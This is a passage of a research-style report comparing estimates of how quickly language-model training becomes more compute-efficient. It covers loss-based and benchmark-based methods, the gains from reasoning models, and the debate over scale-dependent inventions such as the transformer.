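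The 93% also overstates the role of compute in the strict sense. Baevski and Auli went through their small dataset many times, so their training compute was much higher than their dataset size suggests. Part of GPT-3's gain from "more data" came from training on new text instead of repeating old text.

Extrapolating the growth rates gives a more even split between compute and algorithms. Ho and colleagues calculate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. The million-fold figure looks too high, since their cited doubling time of six months gives growth of only about 260,000-fold in nine years. Using that figure lowers compute's share to 55%. Compute still contributed more, but the margin depends heavily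 on the method. The 22,000 figure is purely an extrapolation, since no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000 times.

### Noisy test scores

The formula implies that a year of progress lowers perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 10%. Some changes that have little to do with efficiency lower it by at least as much. Ho and colleagues cite an older network whose perplexity fell by about 30% when its developers split text into word fragments instead of whole words. Undoing odd formatting in one of the Wikipedia test sets lowered perplexity by about 10%. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut another model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.27 to 5.59, which would count as almost four years of progress.

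Such differences only make the estimate less precise if they are scattered randomly over the years, but they would make progress look faster if they became more common over time. Ho and colleagues expect most of them to be random, and one of their checks supports this. They repeated the fit using only the roughly 85% of models that were trained on the training portion of the benchmark they were scored on, and got a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the original 6.1.

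Longer context may account for some of the measured efficiency gain. Newer models can use more of the preceding text when they predict a token, which lowers their loss. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this effect was 10 to 60% as large as the yearly improvement they attribute to algorithms. Handling long passages well depends partly on better algorithms, but it isn't the same as using each FLOP more efficiently.

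### Newer models are also larger

A more serious problem is that developers introduced better methods and larger models at the same time. If every old model were small and every new one large, we couldn't work out how much of the improvement came from methods and how much from size. In the real data, the correlation between release date and size is weaker than that, but it still makes the estimate fragile.

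Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a related bias. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, but some are ahead, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. A developer with better methods might use less data because it can stay ahead without more. The fit would then underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also had the most data, the estimate would be biased the other way. In Whitfill's simulation, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second, with a correlation between method quality and data of magnitude 0.5 in both. These numbers depend on how much developers differ.

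One piece of evidence suggests that the preprint overestimates how fast data efficiency grows. In experiments that vary the data and keep the method fixed, the data exponent is about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the preprint. The growth rate is the yearly shrinkage divided by this exponent, so it could be about nine times too high. Taken literally, this correction would mean that data efficiency improves by about 10% a year instead of about 150%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

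Setting E, the part of the loss that can't be removed, to zero is a likely source of bias. The corrected Chinchilla formula puts E at 1.8, which is a large part of the loss. A formula without E treats the whole loss as removable, so any given improvement, whether from more data or a later date, looks proportionally smaller. The exponent and the yearly shrinkage both come out too low, but their ratio, which determines the halving time, changes much less. Ho and colleagues got a similar halving time, 5.4 months, when they added E. That check is weak, though, because the fit gave an implausible E of zero for their largest Wikipedia dataset. A ninefold error seems unlikely, but the bias could still be substantial in either direction.

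Comparing only models with about the same loss avoids much of this problem. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues did this for two targets, based on the losses of two earlier models, and found that the compute needed halved every 11.7 months for one and every 16.6 months for the other. These are gains of 2.0 and 1.7 times a year, below the main estimate and close to the rate for image classifiers. But each rests on only a few models, and the preprint gave a halving time of 5.9 months for matching GPT-2. The direct evidence is therefore compatible with 2.8 times a year but suggests that the true rate could well be lower.

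### Smooth progress and small models

The formula also uses a constant rate of efficiency improvement, though some inventions brought large gains at once. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, introduced in 2017, had the same effect as multiplying compute by 9.6 at the scale of the largest models of 2023, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That gain is about 23% of all the algorithmic progress in nine years, or about two years of progress at the average rate.

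A test of whether progress had sped up or slowed down allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress was somewhat faster after every cutoff from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. The dataset is too small to detect modest changes. A forecaster can use the 8-month halving time as an average for 2012 to 2023, but it is poor evidence about whether progress was accelerating by the end of that period.

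The average also comes mostly from models much smaller than today's largest. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4e17 and 1e22 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 50,000 times the upper figure. Applying the same rate at that scale assumes that large models gain as much from new methods as small ones do, which later scaling experiments give reason to doubt.

Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves out post-training and distilled models, so compute efficiency measured by what models can do may have grown by more than 2.8 times a year. But estimates based on capabilities, such as those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also span a very wide range.

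### How much compute would GPT-3 need today?

An independent forum post from early 2024 estimated that OpenAI could by then train a model as capable as GPT-3 with about 1/170 of the compute needed in 2020. Over four years, that is an efficiency gain of 3.6 times a year, or a halving time of 6.5 months. The estimate doesn't depend on fitting a trend to old papers.

The estimate multiplies separate savings:

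| Source of the saving | Central guess |
| --- | --- |
| Improved transformer design and training settings | 2.5 times |
| Mixture of experts | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI's unpublished methods | 3.5 times |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data | 3.0 times |
| Better data | 2.2 times |

These multiply to 144. The 170 comes from drawing each saving at random from a range around its central guess. The author left out help from stronger models such as GPT-4 because the aim was to estimate frontier progress rather than catch-up. The estimate also excludes a factor of 2.5 for better use of the chips, because that saves time rather than FLOP.

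Some of these savings are little more than guesses. The first began as a sixfold gain that other researchers measured on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the author reduced it because such gains often shrink at larger scale. The factor of 3.0 for Chinchilla is almost certainly too high. The corrected formula gives 1.6 for GPT-3, and Ho and colleagues lowered their range from 1.75–4 in the preprint to 1.25–1.6 in the NeurIPS version. Using 1.6 reduces the total from 170 to about 90, or 3.1 times a year. The saving from unpublished methods is the most speculative, inferred from things like GPT-4's lead over its competitors. Without it, the total is about 26, or 2.3 times a year.

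Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time with Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4 times a year and Gundlach's estimate of 3 times a year. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Ho and colleagues measured training compute while Gundlach measured running costs, and overtraining raises the first and lowers the second.

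## Is efficiency rising faster when models are judged by what they can do?

Efficiency is probably rising faster when models are judged by what they can do, at least for developers who are catching up. Estimates based on test scores range from about 3-fold to 60-fold growth a year, compared with 2.8-fold for the usual estimate based on loss. Part of the difference comes from real improvements that loss does not capture, and part comes from which tests and models researchers choose.

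### A common score for many benchmarks

No single benchmark works for long. Once several models score close to 100%, it can't separate them, and a harder replacement can't separate older models because they all score close to zero. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind joined benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

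C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

The scale depends on models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose all slopes are 1, so a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark. An old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer one scores 88% on the same benchmark and 50% on a hard one. A third model is tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 88%. The third model is therefore 4 units above the first, though they have no benchmark in common.

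The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They didn't use release dates or training compute, so the fit has no built-in trend with either. It predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that have more than 40 scores. But one capability number per model can't capture specialization. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photo was taken.

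Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores 126, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026. Benchmarks also differ in slope, which is how quickly scores rise with ECI. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

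### Six times less compute each year

To get from capability to efficiency, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* adds a second equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability (C) rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, k × ln(F) can fall by Δb without changing C, so the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

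Estimating k is the hard part. Because newer models are also larger, a line through all models gives compute some of the credit that belongs to methods. The researchers instead estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. They then calculated b for every model. Among the most capable models of their day, leaving out distilled ones, it rose by 0.297 a year:

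exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k. The rates in this table are rounded to one significant figure.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

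When k is low, the formula attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to efficiency. The researchers could not explain Llama 3.1's low k and trusted it less. Diminishing returns may partly explain the low value. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing parameters tenfold lowers loss by about 0.10 across the Llama 2 sizes but by only 0.075 across the larger range of Llama 3.1. If k shrinks as models grow, no single average will be accurate for all model sizes.

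The estimated rate depends on the method. Taking k from all models with known compute gave 2.7 times a year, which is probably too low because of the bias described above. Tracking the models with the best b, rather than the most capable models, gave 9 times a year. Including distilled models gave about 5, so known distillation doesn't seem to explain why the estimate is above 3. This evidence is weak because developers often don't reveal whether they distilled a model.

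The researchers also compared models of similar capability directly, without using k. They found efficiency gains of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. This method can give absurd rates when the models were released close together. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain over a year.

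### Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

The highest estimate also comes from direct comparison, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score threshold, Scher kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them.

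| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16 times |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70 times |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9 times |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210 times |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17 times |
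| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26 times |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16 times |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000 times |

Three higher thresholds had only two record-setters each and gave rates of 2 to 11. The median rate across all twelve thresholds is 16. Scher also took a weighted average on a log scale, excluding those three, and got 57.

Without the threshold of 45, that weighted average would drop to about 25, while the median would still be 16. The line for 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week, so the median summarizes Scher's data better than the 60 in the title.

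To test the result, Scher repeated the analysis with only the most reliable compute estimates and got a median of 13 and a weighted average of 47. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Without them, Scher got 16 and 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. Errors in the data are a bigger concern. An early version of the analysis gave about 200 times a year because a few compute figures were wrong. Since the method selects the model that used the least compute at each threshold, underestimating a model's compute affects the line much more than overestimating it.

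Taking other evidence into account, Scher estimated an efficiency gain of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Shah expected somewhat slower progress but agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took about 3.8e24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year later a model would match it with about 1.9e23 FLOP, and Shah predicted 3e23.

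Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B provides a rough test. According to Epoch AI, it came out in April 2026 and scores 145 on the ECI, the same as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. It has about 3 billion active parameters. If training it took as much compute as its similar-sized predecessor Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Scher puts at 7.8e23 FLOP, the compute needed to score 145 fell about fivefold in six and a half months, or 19-fold a year. That would fit Scher's estimate well, but the compute figure for Qwen 3.6 is an assumption and the forecasts used a different index.

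### Typical models and the most efficient ones

A much larger dataset shows how strongly the choice of models affects the rate. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, converted to log-odds, and fitted

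score = constant + β × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress that all developers share. Between the first and last of three periods, this progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5 times a year, fairly close to the estimates based on loss.

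The least compute any model needed to reach a fixed low score fell much faster, by 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. If these declines took the whole period from January 2023, when a model first reached that score, to March 2025, they equal factors of about 6 and 60 a year. The same dataset can therefore produce nearly the whole range of published estimates.

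Typical and record-setting models differ so much because efficiency varies widely even within one company. After accounting for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. With a spread this wide, releasing more models can set new records by chance. If efficiency is normally distributed on a log scale with that spread, the best of 50 models will on average need about a fifth of the compute of the best of 5, even if methods haven't improved. Developers released many more models in 2025 than in 2023, so some of the measured progress probably comes only from the larger number of attempts.

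Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best available model's performance to compute. They estimate that top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which looks too high. It implies that GPT-4.5 used about 4e27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. If compute grew less, efficiency would have to account for more of the improvement.

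### Which gains are real?

Better post-training is a real gain for both leaders and followers, but estimates based on pretraining loss leave it out. This is the best reason to expect a rate above 3.

Better data also brings real gains, though often narrow ones. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10 times a year would imply a million-fold gain between them. Changes in model design seem far too small to explain that. Better data could explain more of it, particularly text that stronger models wrote for the tasks developers care about. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, Microsoft's models got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers' models did, while DeepSeek's got 2.3 times as much. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which it trained largely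 on such synthetic text.

Distillation and synthetic text are real gains mainly for followers. Leaders benefit only to the extent that they can distill their own earlier models.

Training aimed at benchmarks is harder to judge. Scher's index includes tasks that require a model to use software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Older models score badly partly because they lacked this training, which makes newer ones look more efficient. People who want a model to use tools do benefit, but the efficiency gain may not apply to other work. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was worth 11 times as much compute on a hard mathematics test and 7.5 times as much on MMLU-Pro, possibly because developers had targeted mathematics. Some test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without making a model more capable.

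Comparing models with equal training compute avoids some of these problems. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model from August 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, and it does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates from this that efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. However, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so part of its advantage may come from computation after training.

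### Reasoning models and the cost of longer answers

Reinforcement learning can raise test scores a lot with little change in pretraining loss. It also teaches models to write long reasoning, which improves their answers further but uses more compute per answer.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) tried to express this improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain". The method has three steps:

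1. Fit a curve that predicts benchmark scores from pretraining compute within one company's models.
2. Use the curve to find how much pretraining compute would give the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide that by the compute of the ordinary model it was built from.

The efficiency gain from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was about 9-fold on PhD-level science questions. Estimates across several models and three mathematics and science tests ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

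These figures are rough because OpenAI hasn't said which model o1 came from, and because the curve for a company's earlier models includes improvements in methods as well as compute. That makes compute look more powerful than it is, so the figures may understate the gain. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch checked showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing barely improved.

Ten times as much compute added about 15 ECI points in the Llama 2 family and 8 in Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3, the model it was built from. At those rates, the gain is roughly equivalent to using 3 to 7 times as much compute. This probably understates the benefit of reasoning methods, since V3 had already learned from an earlier reasoning model.

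Epoch AI also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, to separate the gains from reasoning training and longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. If the total gain is 10-fold, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2. Only reasoning training is an efficiency gain in the usual sense, because longer thinking uses more compute on every answer. Extended thinking increased the model's output by 10 to 20 times.

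Suppose two models each have 100 billion active parameters and perform equally well. The first takes 1e25 FLOP to train and writes 500 tokens per answer. The second takes 1e24 FLOP and writes 7,500 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the first model uses about 1e14 FLOP per answer and the second uses 1.5e15. Measured by training compute alone, the second model is ten times as efficient. But after about 6.4 billion answers from each, the second model has used more compute in total.

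Longer answers don't always cancel the efficiency gain. Scher compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later, did better on benchmarks and took an eleventh of the training compute. The newer model wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and cost $38 instead of $3.40 at the prices Scher chose. But it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so by the same 2-FLOP rule it needed less than a third of the computation.

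Whether to count inference depends on what is being forecast. Scher argues that running costs hardly matter for dangerous capabilities, citing a study in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per successful exploit. At that price, an attacker is limited mainly by access to a capable enough model. Shah replies that current models are still far from the most dangerous tasks, and that running costs matter for economically useful work. Both points are reasonable, so a forecast of who could train a dangerous model can mostly ignore inference, while a forecast of total demand for compute should include it.

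### Capability has no natural unit

Another problem with capability scores is that nobody has defined a unit of capability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the ECI scale linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. One could stretch the top of the scale, redraw the curves to match, and predict exactly the same test scores, so the data can't show which version is right.

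This matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew nearly twice as fast from April 2024 onward. On a scale that spaced the scores differently, that change could be larger or smaller.

Stretching the scale in this way never changes the ranking of models. It also doesn't change whether one model matched another with a tenth of the compute, because equal scores stay equal. Scher's method and the compute-equivalent gain therefore don't need a natural unit, though they still depend on which tests go into the score.

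The estimate of 6 times a year is more sensitive to uneven stretching of the scale, because the researchers measured k on Llama models and Δb on the most capable models. If ten times as much compute added 1.5 times as many units at the top of the scale as it did for Llama, k there would be 0.252, and the same rise in b would mean a gain of only a little over 3 times a year. Changing the units throughout, as from miles to kilometers, has no effect, because Δb and k change by the same proportion.

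Comparing the capability scores with METR's time horizon gives some reassurance that the scores are meaningful. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The researchers fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models that had both, and it predicted the rest well, with an R² of 0.85. But the time horizon grows exponentially as capability rises linearly, so how much better one model appears than another depends heavily on which measure is used.

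### The estimates so far

Attempts to combine the evidence also give different results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four estimates and gets an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Ho's best guess for the gain in training compute efficiency, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though Ho says this guess could change for trivial reasons.

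For catch-up, an efficiency gain of 10 to 20 times a year fits the recent data better than a gain of 3 times a year. The case for such a high rate at the frontier is much weaker, because the highest estimates track the cheapest models that match scores other models have already reached.

| Estimate | What is held fixed | Period | Yearly gain | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy at recognizing images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | Does not cover language models |
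| nanochat, excluding hardware | GPT-2's score on 22 tests | 2019–2026 | About 1.9 times | Very low target, and the hardware share is a guess |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | Mostly small models, no post-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, counting running costs | 2024–2025 | About 3 times | Includes savings that developers bought with more training |
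| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | About 3.5 times | One benchmark, uncertain compute figures |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined capability score | Up to 2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) | Depends on three Llama families |
| Scher | Score on a ten-benchmark index | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | Follows only the cheapest models |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | Mathematics and science scores | 2024–2025 | About 10 times, in a single step | Leaves out the cost of longer answers |

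## Do efficiency gains depend on scale?

The largest efficiency gain in the recent history of language models probably depended on scale, which is the strongest objection to treating compute and efficiency as separate trends. The formula for effective compute multiplies physical compute by an efficiency gain, and most estimates use the same gain for small and large models. If a method saves a larger share of compute in larger runs, its measured gain will keep rising as developers scale up, even if nobody invents anything else.

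### How one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose an old and a new training method both follow the scaling law L = E + a × C^(−α), with the same E. The old method has an α of 0.075 and the new one has an α of 0.1. Both reach the same loss with 1e16 FLOP. Beyond that point the new method's loss falls faster, so the old method needs more and more extra compute to match it. If C is the compute used with the new method, then

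efficiency gain = (C / 10¹⁶)^(0.1/0.075 − 1) = (C / 10¹⁶)^(1/3)

| Compute with the new method, FLOP | Compute the old method needs for the same loss | Efficiency gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1e16 | 1e16 | 1 |
| 1e19 | 1e20 | 10 |
| 1e22 | 1e24 | 100 |
| 1e25 | 1e28 | 1,000 |

If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same in every row, and the reducible loss of the two methods would form parallel lines on a chart with logarithmic axes. Different exponents make the lines spread apart.

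If a developer switches to the new method once, never improves it, and increases compute fivefold each year, the developer's efficiency rises 1.7-fold a year relative to the old method. It doesn't rise at all relative to the method the developer was using a year earlier. A method whose gain grows with compute is a scale-dependent innovation.

### Most inventions gave small gains

Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and compared how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

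| Newer component | Older component | Efficiency gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalizing (rescaling) a layer's input | Normalizing its output | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 times |

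These gains don't simply multiply. When the researchers changed the normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule together, they expected a gain of 3.55 times and got 1.33. Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit each other, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than in the older model it came from. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gave a gain of 2.7 times.

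The full change from an older type of network to the modern transformer improved efficiency by 7.9 times at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for components they had not tested: 2 times for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

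### The transformer's steeper curve

The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before, while a transformer can relate all the tokens in a passage to each other directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, none with more than about 30 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute:

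LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

According to these fits, the transformer is about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and about 15 times at 1e16. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. So the switch to transformers made the curve steeper, and later changes to the transformer's components mostly shifted it.

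Chinchilla's correction to the balance of parameters and data also depends on scale. Kaplan and colleagues' advice does little harm in small runs, but it makes models increasingly oversized as compute grows. Extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get this breakdown:

| Source | Efficiency gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
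| Chinchilla's correction | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the total. The first version of the study, from November 2025, put the total at 6,930, and a revision a year later cut it to 3,360. That is a gain of 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with Ho and colleagues' 2.8. (The rates are a better comparison than the totals, since Ho and colleagues calculated their 22,000 for 2014 to 2023.)

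The split between the first two rows is less certain than their combined effect, because the researchers measured both changes together and then divided the gain between them. They used DeepMind's original constants to get 3.7 for the Chinchilla row. The corrected constants give about 2.4, which would make the transformer's gain larger.

### How far the result rests on extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues infer that much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from growing compute, and that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress too. The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers with mixture of experts gains 63% in efficiency each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant 2 times, so its growth rate relative to them is zero.

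Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's results to separate the two effects. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed fixed at 1e18 FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

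The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, but according to the researchers' fits, an LSTM would need about 1.7e25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3e22. The estimate therefore extrapolates the LSTM curve eight orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 1e16 FLOP unchanged, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively, equivalent to 1.8 or 2.6 times a year. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

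The LSTMs may also not have been as good as they could be. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, but very little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, though in the experiments LSTMs with two layers scaled worse than those with one.

### Byrnes's objection to a single yearly rate

Steven Byrnes builds on this result in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says language-model training is outside his expertise, argues that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, 3 or 4 times a year, combine several kinds of progress that won't all continue in the same way.

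The switch to transformers and Chinchilla's correction each happened once. Byrnes guesses that other improvements to the learning algorithm have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Optimizing code for particular chips takes constant work, but the gains have a ceiling, since a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity and a number can't have fewer than 1 bit. Better data matters a lot for benchmark scores, though Byrnes doesn't quantify this. He thinks distillation is the main reason running costs fall by a factor of 3 each year. Methods for handling long passages are also important, but he found no good way to quantify them.

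Byrnes also suspects that some estimates count hardware twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend more time exchanging data, and its engineers later bring usage back to 60%. If the company calls this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also counts the new chips as growth in compute, an outsider who multiplies the two will overestimate progress. Byrnes thinks this could explain part of Dario Amodei's guess of a 4-fold gain each year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. One commenter pointed out that Amodei gave 4-fold as the current rate, not as the rate for the whole period.

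In the replies, a commenter listed the share of theoretical chip capacity that large training runs had used: 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure on the list was 55%. This leaves little room for optimization to explain exponential growth in efficiency.

The same commenter argued that the ablations left out most of what developers had invented, and listed 15 techniques from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. Gundlach replied that the study covered only 2012 to 2023, so later inventions such as Muon were outside its scope. In response, Byrnes raised the guess for the learning algorithm's gain from 3–5 times to 10 times. The guess is imprecise, since a few comments were enough to double it, but even a tenfold gain in eight years is far slower than the usual estimates imply.

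Another reply was that distillation, if it is a single invention, should cut running costs once and then stop helping. Byrnes answered that the teacher models keep improving. A 40-billion-parameter student with a newer, stronger teacher might match a 100-billion-parameter student with an older one, so costs can keep falling without any change to the method. This argument is convincing, but it makes the fall in running costs depend on developers continuing to train better large models.

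The most important objection is about post-training. A commenter argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain because it lets a small model match a larger one that hasn't had it. Byrnes puts it in a separate category of changes that efficiency doesn't really capture. That is reasonable for explaining estimates based on loss, but it means that the estimate of 30% a year can't be compared with estimates based on test scores, which include post-training.

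A further reply questioned whether Ho and colleagues' method would mistake growing compute for progress, since their data includes many transformers of different sizes from after 2018. If later transformers were no better than earlier ones of the same size, a good fit should show no progress among them. This is right in principle, but Ho and colleagues fitted one set of exponents to LSTMs and transformers together, and newer models tended to be larger, so their data can't reliably separate progress from growth in compute.

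### Epoch AI's assessment

Anson Ho, who led that earlier work, largely accepts the criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho now thinks almost all existing estimates of progress were misleading, because they credited new algorithms with gains that came from better data or from running a few scale-dependent algorithms at larger scale.

Ho doesn't think scale dependence explains all of the efficiency gains. The evidence for it comes mainly from one study of very small models. The study's estimate of the yearly efficiency gain, 2.2 times in the first version, is well below Ho's guess of 10 times. Models also improved a lot in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. An old method that works better in larger runs can't explain that improvement, but better data can.

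Beren Millidge argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress", meaning the improvement that compute doesn't explain, comes from better data. Data improvements can become more or less valuable in larger runs, so these gains may depend on scale.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold efficiency gain per year, but this estimate has the same weakness as Ho and colleagues'. It assumes that better methods add the same amount of capability at every level of compute. If better methods instead make capability rise faster with compute, the share of compute they save will differ between small and large runs. The paper acknowledges this possibility and leaves it for future work.

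### Experiments at several scales

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at multiple scales among the data that economists most need to model AI progress. A few recent experiments provide such estimates, but their results don't all agree.

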